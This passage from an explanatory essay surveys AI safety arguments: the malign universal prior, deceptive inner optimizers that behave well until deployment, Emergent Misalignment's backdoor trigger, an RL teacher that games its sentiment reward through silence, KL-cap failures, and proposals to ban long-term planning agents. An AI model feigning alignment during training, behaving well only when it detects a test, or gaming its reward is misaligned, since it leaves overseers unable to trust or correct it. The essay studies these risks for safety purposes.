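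The two sides disagree about how long a program must be to describe that distribution. Christiano doubts that a program specifying "data worth manipulating" would be shorter than one running a simple universe whose inhabitants work out which data that is, though nobody has calculated either length.

They also disagree about whether the beings could control what the predictor reads. In Cohen's *Response to "What does the universal prior actually look like?"* (2021), the beings' universe runs on the work tapes of a Turing machine, a simple idealized computer. The predictor reads a separate output tape, which has no effect on their universe, so they can't observe the rule that connects the two. A small machine with 80 output instructions, each of which writes 0, writes 1 or does nothing, has 3⁸⁰ possible rules, or about 10³⁸. Cohen argues that no amount of intelligence would help the beings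 guess the right one.

Christiano answered that they could try to influence many rules at once, for example by building a quadrillion cameras or arranging matter in star-sized clumps. Only a tiny fraction of rules would be affected, but he thought the fraction that read one particular camera on Earth was far smaller.

In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, a former skeptic comes to take the argument more seriously. The idealized predictor does not assume that its data come from a decision-maker, so the direct explanation needs extra bits to specify a decision-maker rather than, say, the inside of a star. The explanation involving the beings can leave out much of this information because they want to influence only decision-makers. The essay still ends with a guess that the argument fails in practice, since the beings would need a simple universe, fairly quick evolution,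 a lot of computing power and a strong interest in other universes.

A more basic obstacle for a trained imitator is that simulating a universe until life evolves takes vastly more computation than a neural network performs when it chooses an action. According to Cohen and Hutter, Christiano considers his argument only possibly correct for the advanced systems people will actually build. Even the idealized imitator in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* would query the demonstrator instead of copying the planted error, as long as her true policy was in the top set.

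### An inner optimizer that waits

A betrayal of this kind doesn't require another universe. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), Hubinger, van Merwijk, Mikulik and colleagues argue that ordinary training might produce an inner optimizer, because a system that searches for good actions can cope with situations its training never covered. They illustrate this with a simple model. Training has P bits of optimization power to spend, on a task with N variants that each need a different policy. It costs f(x) bits to build a system that can do x bits of optimizing for itself on any variant, and training spreads what is left over all N. Each variant then receives

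(P − f(x)) / N + x

If f(x) is 10x, one more bit of inner optimization takes 10/N bits of training from each variant and gives it 1 bit. This is a net gain when there are more than ten variants, and people face far more than ten kinds of situation. Hubinger and colleagues add that predicting people might require something like human judgment, "complete with internal motives for making one decision over another."

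An inner optimizer with the wrong goal might behave well in training so that training leaves its goal alone. "Risks from Learned Optimization" calls this deceptive alignment. In its example, the designers want an agent to reach corner A of a grid, but the agent wants to reach corner B. There are five runs, and training can modify the agent only after the first two. If the agent heads for B on the first run, training changes its goal and it reaches B only once. If it goes to A twice, it keeps its goal and reaches B three times. The strategy requires the agent to have a goal that extends beyond the next update, know what training selects for, and expect the threat of modification to end.

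Cohen and Hutter point out that this agent is a reinforcement learner, and that the 2019 paper claims only that deceptive alignment could happen. Hubinger maintains that the argument applies to any kind of training. In the version for imitation learning, the optimizer outputs what a human would do until training ends, then pursues its own goal.

Cohen and Hutter doubt that such an optimizer would know it was in training. It exists only because it helps the network predict accurately, so it doesn't need to model anything that happens after the network produces its output. It may know a lot about Earth, since it helps predict people who live there, but it has never observed its own choices affecting anything outside the computation. A perfect description of Earth would cover the network's actual output but not what would follow from a different one. To compare possible outputs, the optimizer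 would need an extra rule for that, which would make its model more complicated.

Cohen and Hutter respond similarly to an argument Yudkowsky made in 2008. He reasoned that good prediction requires choosing what to think about, that these choices serve a goal, and that most goals are easier to achieve with control over humanity. Cohen and Hutter reply that the goal here is to make one accurate prediction, and that the simplest model of what the choices affect includes only the computation itself.

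Hubinger and colleagues disagree with them about whether the optimizer would work out its situation, suggesting that it could do so from what it reads, as a system that forecasts technology stocks might from news about AI. An imitator of human text does read about computers and training. But the requirement that the optimizer's goal extend beyond the next update seems hard to meet. *Risks from Learned Optimization* considers such goals most plausible when the training setup encourages them, for example when actions have lasting consequences from one episode to the next. When an imitator learns from a fixed set of records, its prediction about one record doesn't affect what the next one contains.

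Cohen and Hutter also argue that training would gradually remove the optimizer. Some part of the network must work out what a human would do, and during training the optimizer's only useful job is to approve the result every time, which takes no intelligence. Gradient descent should therefore replace the optimizer with a constant "yes" and put its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, to better use. The optimizer can't prevent this, because its only real choice is whether to approve, and one such choice can't keep a large number of parameters from changing.

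This may happen more slowly than they suggest. Suppose the approval passes through a switch with the standard S-shaped response, set to 0.9999 on a scale from 0 to 1. The slope there is about 0.0001, compared with 0.25 in the middle, so updates to everything behind the switch would be about 2,500 times weaker. A useless optimizer might then remain for a long time, unless the training method also shrinks parameters that aren't contributing.

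Cohen and Hutter say their argument is "not a knockdown argument," because it depends on the network's architecture. If different parts of the network share weights, the optimizer might be inside the part that imitates humans. They still expect the optimizer to decay. They compare it to a network that learns to name the subject of an image and the artist of a recording, then gradually loses its ability to name artists if training continues on images alone.

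The comparison is less reassuring when the two jobs need the same skill. A network that imitates people has to imitate their planning, so training would preserve the planning machinery. Only the optimizer's separate goal and its rule for when to act on that goal would decay.

### Imitating the wrong character

An imitator could also be dangerous without a hidden planner, if it imitates someone dangerous. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which Yoshua Bengio wrote with Cohen and others, notes that language models learn from every kind of person whose writing is in their training data, and that a prompt can evoke a persona with goals the prompt doesn't mention. The paper predicts that models will absorb malicious behavior, self-preservation and power-seeking this way. This is a good reason to expect harm from careless imitation, but a weaker reason to expect extinction,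 since power-hungry people have not managed to take over the world.

In the writer Gwern Branwen's 2022 story "It looks like you're trying to take over the world", an imitator adopts a more exotic persona. It concludes that its recent actions belong to the origin story of a superintelligent AI, and continues that story by taking over. Cohen and Hutter reply that this is unlikely unless someone arranges it. They add that a human author who can describe the takeover of a fictional world doesn't know how to take over the real one.

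In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan, Warncke and colleagues (2025) tested how training a model on one kind of bad behavior affects its behavior elsewhere. They further trained GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, on 6,000 examples of an assistant answering coding requests with insecure code without warning the user. This training was purely supervised, meaning it made the recorded answers more probable and used no reward. They then asked the model eight open-ended questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. About 20 percent of its answers were misaligned, including statements that AIs should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers. Another version was trained on similar code, but the users in its examples had asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as a computer security class. It almost never gave misaligned answers.

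The comparison suggests that the model learned what sort of character would slip security holes into someone's code, and then played that character elsewhere. The imitation isn't faithful, because a programmer who hides security holes probably doesn't want machines to enslave humanity. The model's answers sound more like a science fiction villain's. Supervised training can therefore produce a model that fits its data but generalizes in a way few real people would. This is a reason not to rely on training alone to keep an imitator humanlike in unfamiliar situations.

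The GPT-4o experiment is much weaker evidence about faithful imitation of ordinary humans. The examples showed an assistant behaving badly, and GPT-4o had already been through reinforcement learning. The misaligned answers were also mostly statements rather than actions, and showed no sign of a long-term plan. A more capable imitator might predict its demonstrator's behavior more accurately.

In another version of the experiment, the assistant wrote insecure code only when the request contained a particular trigger. The trained model gave misaligned answers to the eight questions about 50 percent of the time when the trigger was present and less than 0.1 percent of the time when it was absent. Ordinary testing would probably have missed the misalignment, just as it would miss an inner optimizer that waits for deployment. But the researchers had put the trigger in the training data themselves,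 and the model did not need a goal of its own to respond to it.

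## Reinforcement learning on top of imitation, and the proposal to forbid long-term planning agents

Developers train the leading language models on human text and then use RL to reward answers that people like or that a program can check, so these models are not pure imitators. In a 2024 interview with the Center for AI Policy, Cohen called the result an "unholy hybrid." He would classify such models as RL agents, "just not very strong ones," because they got their strength from imitating text. The case for imitation helps with these systems only if the initial training on human text restrains the RL that follows.

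### Staying close to a base policy

Developers try to arrange this by keeping the model close to its base policy, the predictive model it was before RL began. They measure the distance with the KL divergence. For a new policy π and a base policy β, it is

KL(π‖β) = Σ π(a) · ln(π(a) / β(a))

where the sum runs over everything the model might do. Suppose the base policy would insult a customer once in 1,000 conversations. A policy that always insults the customer has a KL divergence of ln 1000, or about 6.9 nats. If the base policy would never do it, the divergence is infinite. A cap on the KL divergence therefore rules out anything the base policy would never do and makes rare behavior expensive.

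The weak point is that the base policy only approximates the people it learned from. Suppose a bookkeeper never wires money abroad, but an imitator trained on limited data gives it a 1 percent chance. The imitator is still a good one, with KL(bookkeeper‖imitator) of only 0.01 nats. A policy that copies the imitator exactly has KL(policy‖imitator) of 0, but KL(policy‖bookkeeper) is infinite because the policy sometimes wires money abroad and she never does. Training the imitator makes KL(bookkeeper‖imitator) small but does not limit KL(policy‖bookkeeper).

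In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen and colleagues prove that a capable agent could exploit this gap on a grand scale. Their base policy is an ideal Bayesian imitator that considers every computable hypothesis about the demonstrator and halves a hypothesis's starting weight for each extra bit in its program. Let E be some simple event that has never happened, such as the agent sending an email to the White House, and let v be a total reward just below the best the agent could expect. The proof has three steps:

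1. Every hypothesis about the demonstrator has a twin that makes the same predictions until E happens. After that, the twin predicts that the demonstrator will search for a plan worth more than v and carry it out. The twin's program is longer by at most Δ bits.
2. The twin therefore starts with at least 2^(−Δ) times the weight of the original. Until E happens, no evidence can separate the two, so the twin keeps its share however much data the imitator sees.
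3. When E happens, at least 2^(−Δ) of the imitator's credence supports the reward-maximizing plan. An agent that switches to that plan departs from the imitator by at most Δ bits, or about 0.69Δ nats, over the rest of its life.

Here the twin leaves the optimizer freer to act, whereas the same kind of twin made the pessimistic agent cautious because that agent had to treat it as a threat.

The size of Δ depends on four program lengths. The first is a small constant for the search itself. The second is the length of the rule for scoring outcomes, which is tiny if the rule only adds up rewards. The third is the length of a program that recognizes E. The fourth is the length needed to specify the product of v and the probability the imitator assigned to the whole history so far, which the search takes as input. Since v is adjustable, the agent can give up a little reward to make this number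 shorter to write. If the history had a probability of about 2^(−1,000,000), writing the product to within 1 percent would take roughly 30 bits.

Suppose Δ is 100 bits, or about 69 nats. If a developer allows the model 0.01 nats per token (a word or part of one), the total allowance reaches 69 nats after 6,900 tokens. The cap therefore has to be tight and apply to the agent's whole lifetime.

Neither the demonstrator's character nor the amount of training data appears in the bound. With more data, more of the simple events have already occurred, so E only has to be slightly more complicated. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event yet to occur grows more slowly than any computable function that goes to infinity, and so more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of time. They compare this to self-driving cars, which keep encountering unprecedented road conditions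 despite enormous datasets.

Replacing the KL divergence with another measure may make things worse. Total variation distance, for example, compares the probabilities themselves rather than their ratios. With a cap on this distance, only the reward-maximizing actions become more likely, even if the base policy is a perfect copy of a trusted person.

The theorem is about an ideal imitator that nobody can build, and it shows only that a near-optimal policy with a small KL penalty exists. A real neural network might assign much less probability to its demonstrator suddenly starting to maximize reward. Cohen and colleagues answer that the ideal imitator represents extremely careful, open-minded reasoning, so its failure should worry people whose systems are becoming more careful and open-minded.

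### The teacher who stopped talking

To see whether anything similar happens in practice, Cohen and colleagues had an RL agent play a teacher in a conversation with a student. Mixtral, an open language model that had been trained only to predict text, wrote the student's lines and also served as the teacher's base policy. A small sentiment model scored how positive each student reply was, from 0 to 1, and the teacher received the score as its reward. The conversation ended after 256 tokens. The researchers gave each agent a fixed KL budget of 10 or 20 nats for the whole conversation, because the usual per-token penalty either had little effect on the agent or was too strong for it to overcome.

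The teacher learned to say nothing, because an empty reply from the student counts as neutral, earns 0.5, and uses so few tokens that many fit into one conversation. If a friendly exchange took 50 tokens and earned 0.9, five of them would earn 4.5, while silent exchanges of 8 tokens each would earn about 16 in the same number of tokens. The 20-nat agents switched from double to single spacing to fit in more exchanges. The 10-nat agents spent nearly their whole budget trying to force the student into silence, but had only moderate success.

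Most of the divergence came at the start. Once a few turns of the transcript were empty, Mixtral predicted more empty turns, so staying silent added almost no further divergence. Longer conversations with the same limit on total divergence had at least as high a proportion of silence, although their divergence per token was lower. A developer who watches only the per-token average could miss this.

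A budget of 10 nats lets an agent adopt any behavior that the base policy would produce about once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one real conversation in 22,000 has a teacher who keeps answering a student's remarks with silence. The agent was therefore probably further from the human data than from Mixtral, which is the gap that the theorem describes.

GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model, then compared pairs of transcripts. It judged the base model's transcripts better than the 10-nat agents' in 84.7 percent of comparisons and better than the 20-nat agents' in 88.7 percent. With the larger budget, the agents earned more reward but taught less well.

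The experiment tests only part of the theory, as Cohen and colleagues acknowledge. It shows an optimizer finding a simple behavior that the imitator had failed to rule out. But that behavior, silence, would be simple even if it didn't maximize reward, so the experiment doesn't support the claim that reward maximization in general is simple enough for an imitator to fail to rule it out. The researchers also discarded one of the four 10-nat agents for earning too little reward, so the results describe agents that optimized successfully. The result is good evidence that a KL cap can fail to keep a model humanlike, but weak evidence that the model would then try to gain power.

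### A base policy that never overrates an action

The pessimistic imitator, which gives each action the lowest probability that any hypothesis in its top set assigns, would fix the constraint. As long as the demonstrator's true policy is in the top set, the imitator never gives an action more probability than she would. Any policy within 10 nats of the imitator is then also within 10 nats of the demonstrator. In the bookkeeper's case, the true policy gives the foreign transfer a probability of 0, so the imitator does too, and no finite budget allows it. Cohen and colleagues describe this as a change from "Don't do anything I wouldn't do" to "Don't do anything I mightn't do."

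This makes safety depend on the choice of demonstrators. A budget of 10 nats still lets the agent regularly do something they would do once in 22,000 lifetimes, so they have to be people who would essentially never do what the budget is meant to prevent. If no action fits the budget, the agent has to stop and ask for help.

Nobody can build this yet, because finding the top set is intractable. Training several models and comparing them, as Kosoy suggested, might be a step toward it. But where a catastrophe is possible, Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to endorse that approach without a strong argument that the models cover all the plausible hypotheses.

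Ebtekar and Cohen (April 2026) keep a reward maximizer but restrain it differently. The agent's real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but its prior allows for a reward as low as −L. After a long run of good rewards, it has little to gain from a novel scheme and a great deal to lose. A trusted mentor takes over whenever the agent's expected value falls to −1 or below, and mentors also act at random times that become rarer. With L at 1,000, even a 0.2 percent chance of permanent disaster is enough to trigger the handover. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent comes to match its best mentor at almost all times, and that if L is large enough, the optimizer never causes a given simple event before a mentor has. The required L doubles with each extra bit needed to describe the event. The agent is uncomputable, and it might build a successor that lacks these restraints.

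### The price in capability

All these remedies make the agent less capable than an unrestrained one could be. Cohen and colleagues say their paper has "no roadmap to A+ performance," only to decently superhuman performance that is not catastrophic. Golden Handcuffs, like the earlier pessimistic agent, may block good novelties along with bad ones. Cohen's sealed room would be awkward for a business that needs constant contact with the outside world.

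People can often recognize a good result that they couldn't produce. A doctor would reward a cure for malaria, even if finding it took many steps that no doctor would have thought of. Requiring a system to stay close to human behavior may rule out those steps along with the dangerous ones.

It is also unclear how a pure imitator could keep learning new things. A chemist who works on a new class of drugs for ten years learns things that appear in none of her earlier records. To imitate her tenth year, a system would have to learn those things too, and copying her past actions may not teach it how. In principle, a perfect imitator would learn as she does, and Cohen expects a group of imitators overseeing one another to work like a human organization, which can make discoveries. It is much less certain that a trained network could keep learning this way for years, and RL is a more direct way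 to learn new things.

Cohen also grants that an imitator might be more capable than its output shows, because predicting a mediocre essay exactly can take more skill than writing one. In the Center for AI Policy interview, he says retraining such a system toward another objective might bring out that ability, though he isn't sure how easily. This possibility gives developers a strong reason to add RL.

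### Long tasks and long horizons

Models can already do long tasks. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person, and reports each model's "time horizon," the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* puts the time horizon of GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, at around 2 hours 17 minutes on tasks that mostly involve software. In January, METR (2026) put Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at around 4 hours 49 minutes (95 percent confidence interval: 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes). By May, METR was warning that its tasks could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. In November, it published new results in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time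 Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update adds much longer tasks and that some capabilities are still improving exponentially. In METR's original plot, time horizons doubled every four months.

METR's time horizon is different from the planning horizon in Cohen's argument. METR explains that its figure measures a task's difficulty and that models usually finish several times faster than people. Suppose a model takes three hours to do a programming job that would take a person 20 hours, and gets a single reward at the end. If nothing after that counts toward its objective, its planning horizon is three hours, and it gains nothing from power it could use only next year. An agent can also have an objective that includes reward a million steps ahead and still be too weak to finish a ten-minute office task.

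The two are likely to grow together, because training a model on longer jobs means rewarding it for results that arrive later. The gains from RL so far are uneven. Newsroom America reports that RL has driven progress in coding and math, but that when models designed evaluations for METR's staff, the staff found none of them useful. Cohen's 2024 description of language models as weak reinforcement learners now looks dated for software, but it may still fit work where success takes a long time to show or is hard to define, which would include most long-term plans.

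### The proposal in *Science*

In April 2024, Cohen and colleagues proposed in *Science* a ban on sufficiently capable long-term planning agents (LTPAs). An LTPA is an algorithm designed to produce plans and to prefer those it expects to better serve a given goal over a long time horizon. Long-horizon RL agents are the central example, but any system that selects plans this way has a similar incentive to deceive people and escape their control.

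An imitator falls outside the definition because it selects the action its demonstrator would probably take, regardless of the consequences. Cohen told the Center for AI Policy that regulators could exempt systems that are "basically like pure human imitations," however capable. Since the definition depends on what a system is designed to do, it would miss a dangerous planner that arose inside an imitator by accident. The safety of the exemption therefore depends on the argument that this won't happen. Language models with RL on top are harder to classify. A model rewarded for single answers hardly plans over a long horizon, but one rewarded for a company's profits over several years would seem to meet the definition.

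Cohen says some possible LTPAs would be "not only benign but magnificent," but nobody knows how to make them or check that they are safe. If a test gives a capable agent a real chance to escape, the agent might escape. A test in a simulated world works only while the agent believes the simulation is real. Once it can recognize a test, it has every reason to behave well until it is deployed. Cohen imagines years of research and hundreds of papers showing that simulations work on every existing agent, and says it would all be irrelevant to the first agent that sees through them.

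This is the strongest part of the case for a ban, since the usual alternative is to let developers build a system and then require them to test it. But it applies only to agents above a certain level of ability, and Cohen saw the danger in agents more advanced than those of 2024. The paper on the 2025 experiment likewise describes the systems of its time as too weak to show the theorized failure exactly.

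Regulators would have to set the threshold for prohibition without testing systems for dangerous capabilities. Cohen suggests that they list the capabilities an agent would need to take over human infrastructure, then estimate what resources and kind of training could produce them. A system trained with enough resources would count as dangerous whether or not anyone had seen it use those capabilities. The amount of computation used in training could serve as a crude measure. In the interview, Cohen wavers between a threshold of 10 to the "20 something" operations and 10 to the "30 something," so the idea was still far from a usable rule.

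The ban would come with mandatory reporting and production controls, so governments could stop unlawful development before anyone finished an agent. For other countries, Cohen suggests restricting access to the necessary resources or signing treaties with verification. He accepts that the rules would also block some harmless systems. Better research could narrow the prohibited category, but he doesn't think governments can wait for it.

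### A rival rule and the existing laws

In *AI Agents Should be Regulated*, Osogami (2025) agrees that nobody should build LTPAs but objects to the *Science* proposal's reliance on training compute, the only specific criterion it offers. Much of an agent's ability to reason now comes from computation it performs while running. Limiting that computation would be difficult because agents can store results, share them and keep learning, which makes it unclear where one run ends.

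Osogami, a researcher at IBM, would instead limit how many actions an agent may take in a row without human involvement. If experience shows that sequences of, say, 99 actions carry very little risk, regulators could allow 100. Anyone can count actions, whereas a planning horizon may be hard to observe. But a patient agent could behave well in shorter sequences and misbehave once it was allowed a longer one, the same weakness Cohen finds in testing. The limit also applies regardless of how the agent chooses its actions, so it would stop an imitator that answers routine emails all day, although on Cohen's account such a system is among the safest to leave unsupervised.

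The EU AI Act and California's SB 53, signed in 2025, set thresholds based on the computation used in training, and neither bans long-term planners or exempts imitators. The EU law presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and then requires technical documentation and other safeguards from the developer. SB 53's threshold is 10²⁶ operations, and it relies mainly on transparency and incident reporting. By Osogami's estimate, training Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took about 4 × 10²⁵ operations, nearly all of which would have gone into predicting text. A pure imitator of that size would come under the EU's rules for the most capable models, while a smaller agent that planned years ahead could stay below the threshold. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, was aimed at mass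 casualties and at damage of half a billion dollars or more, and Cohen said it was not really about loss of control.
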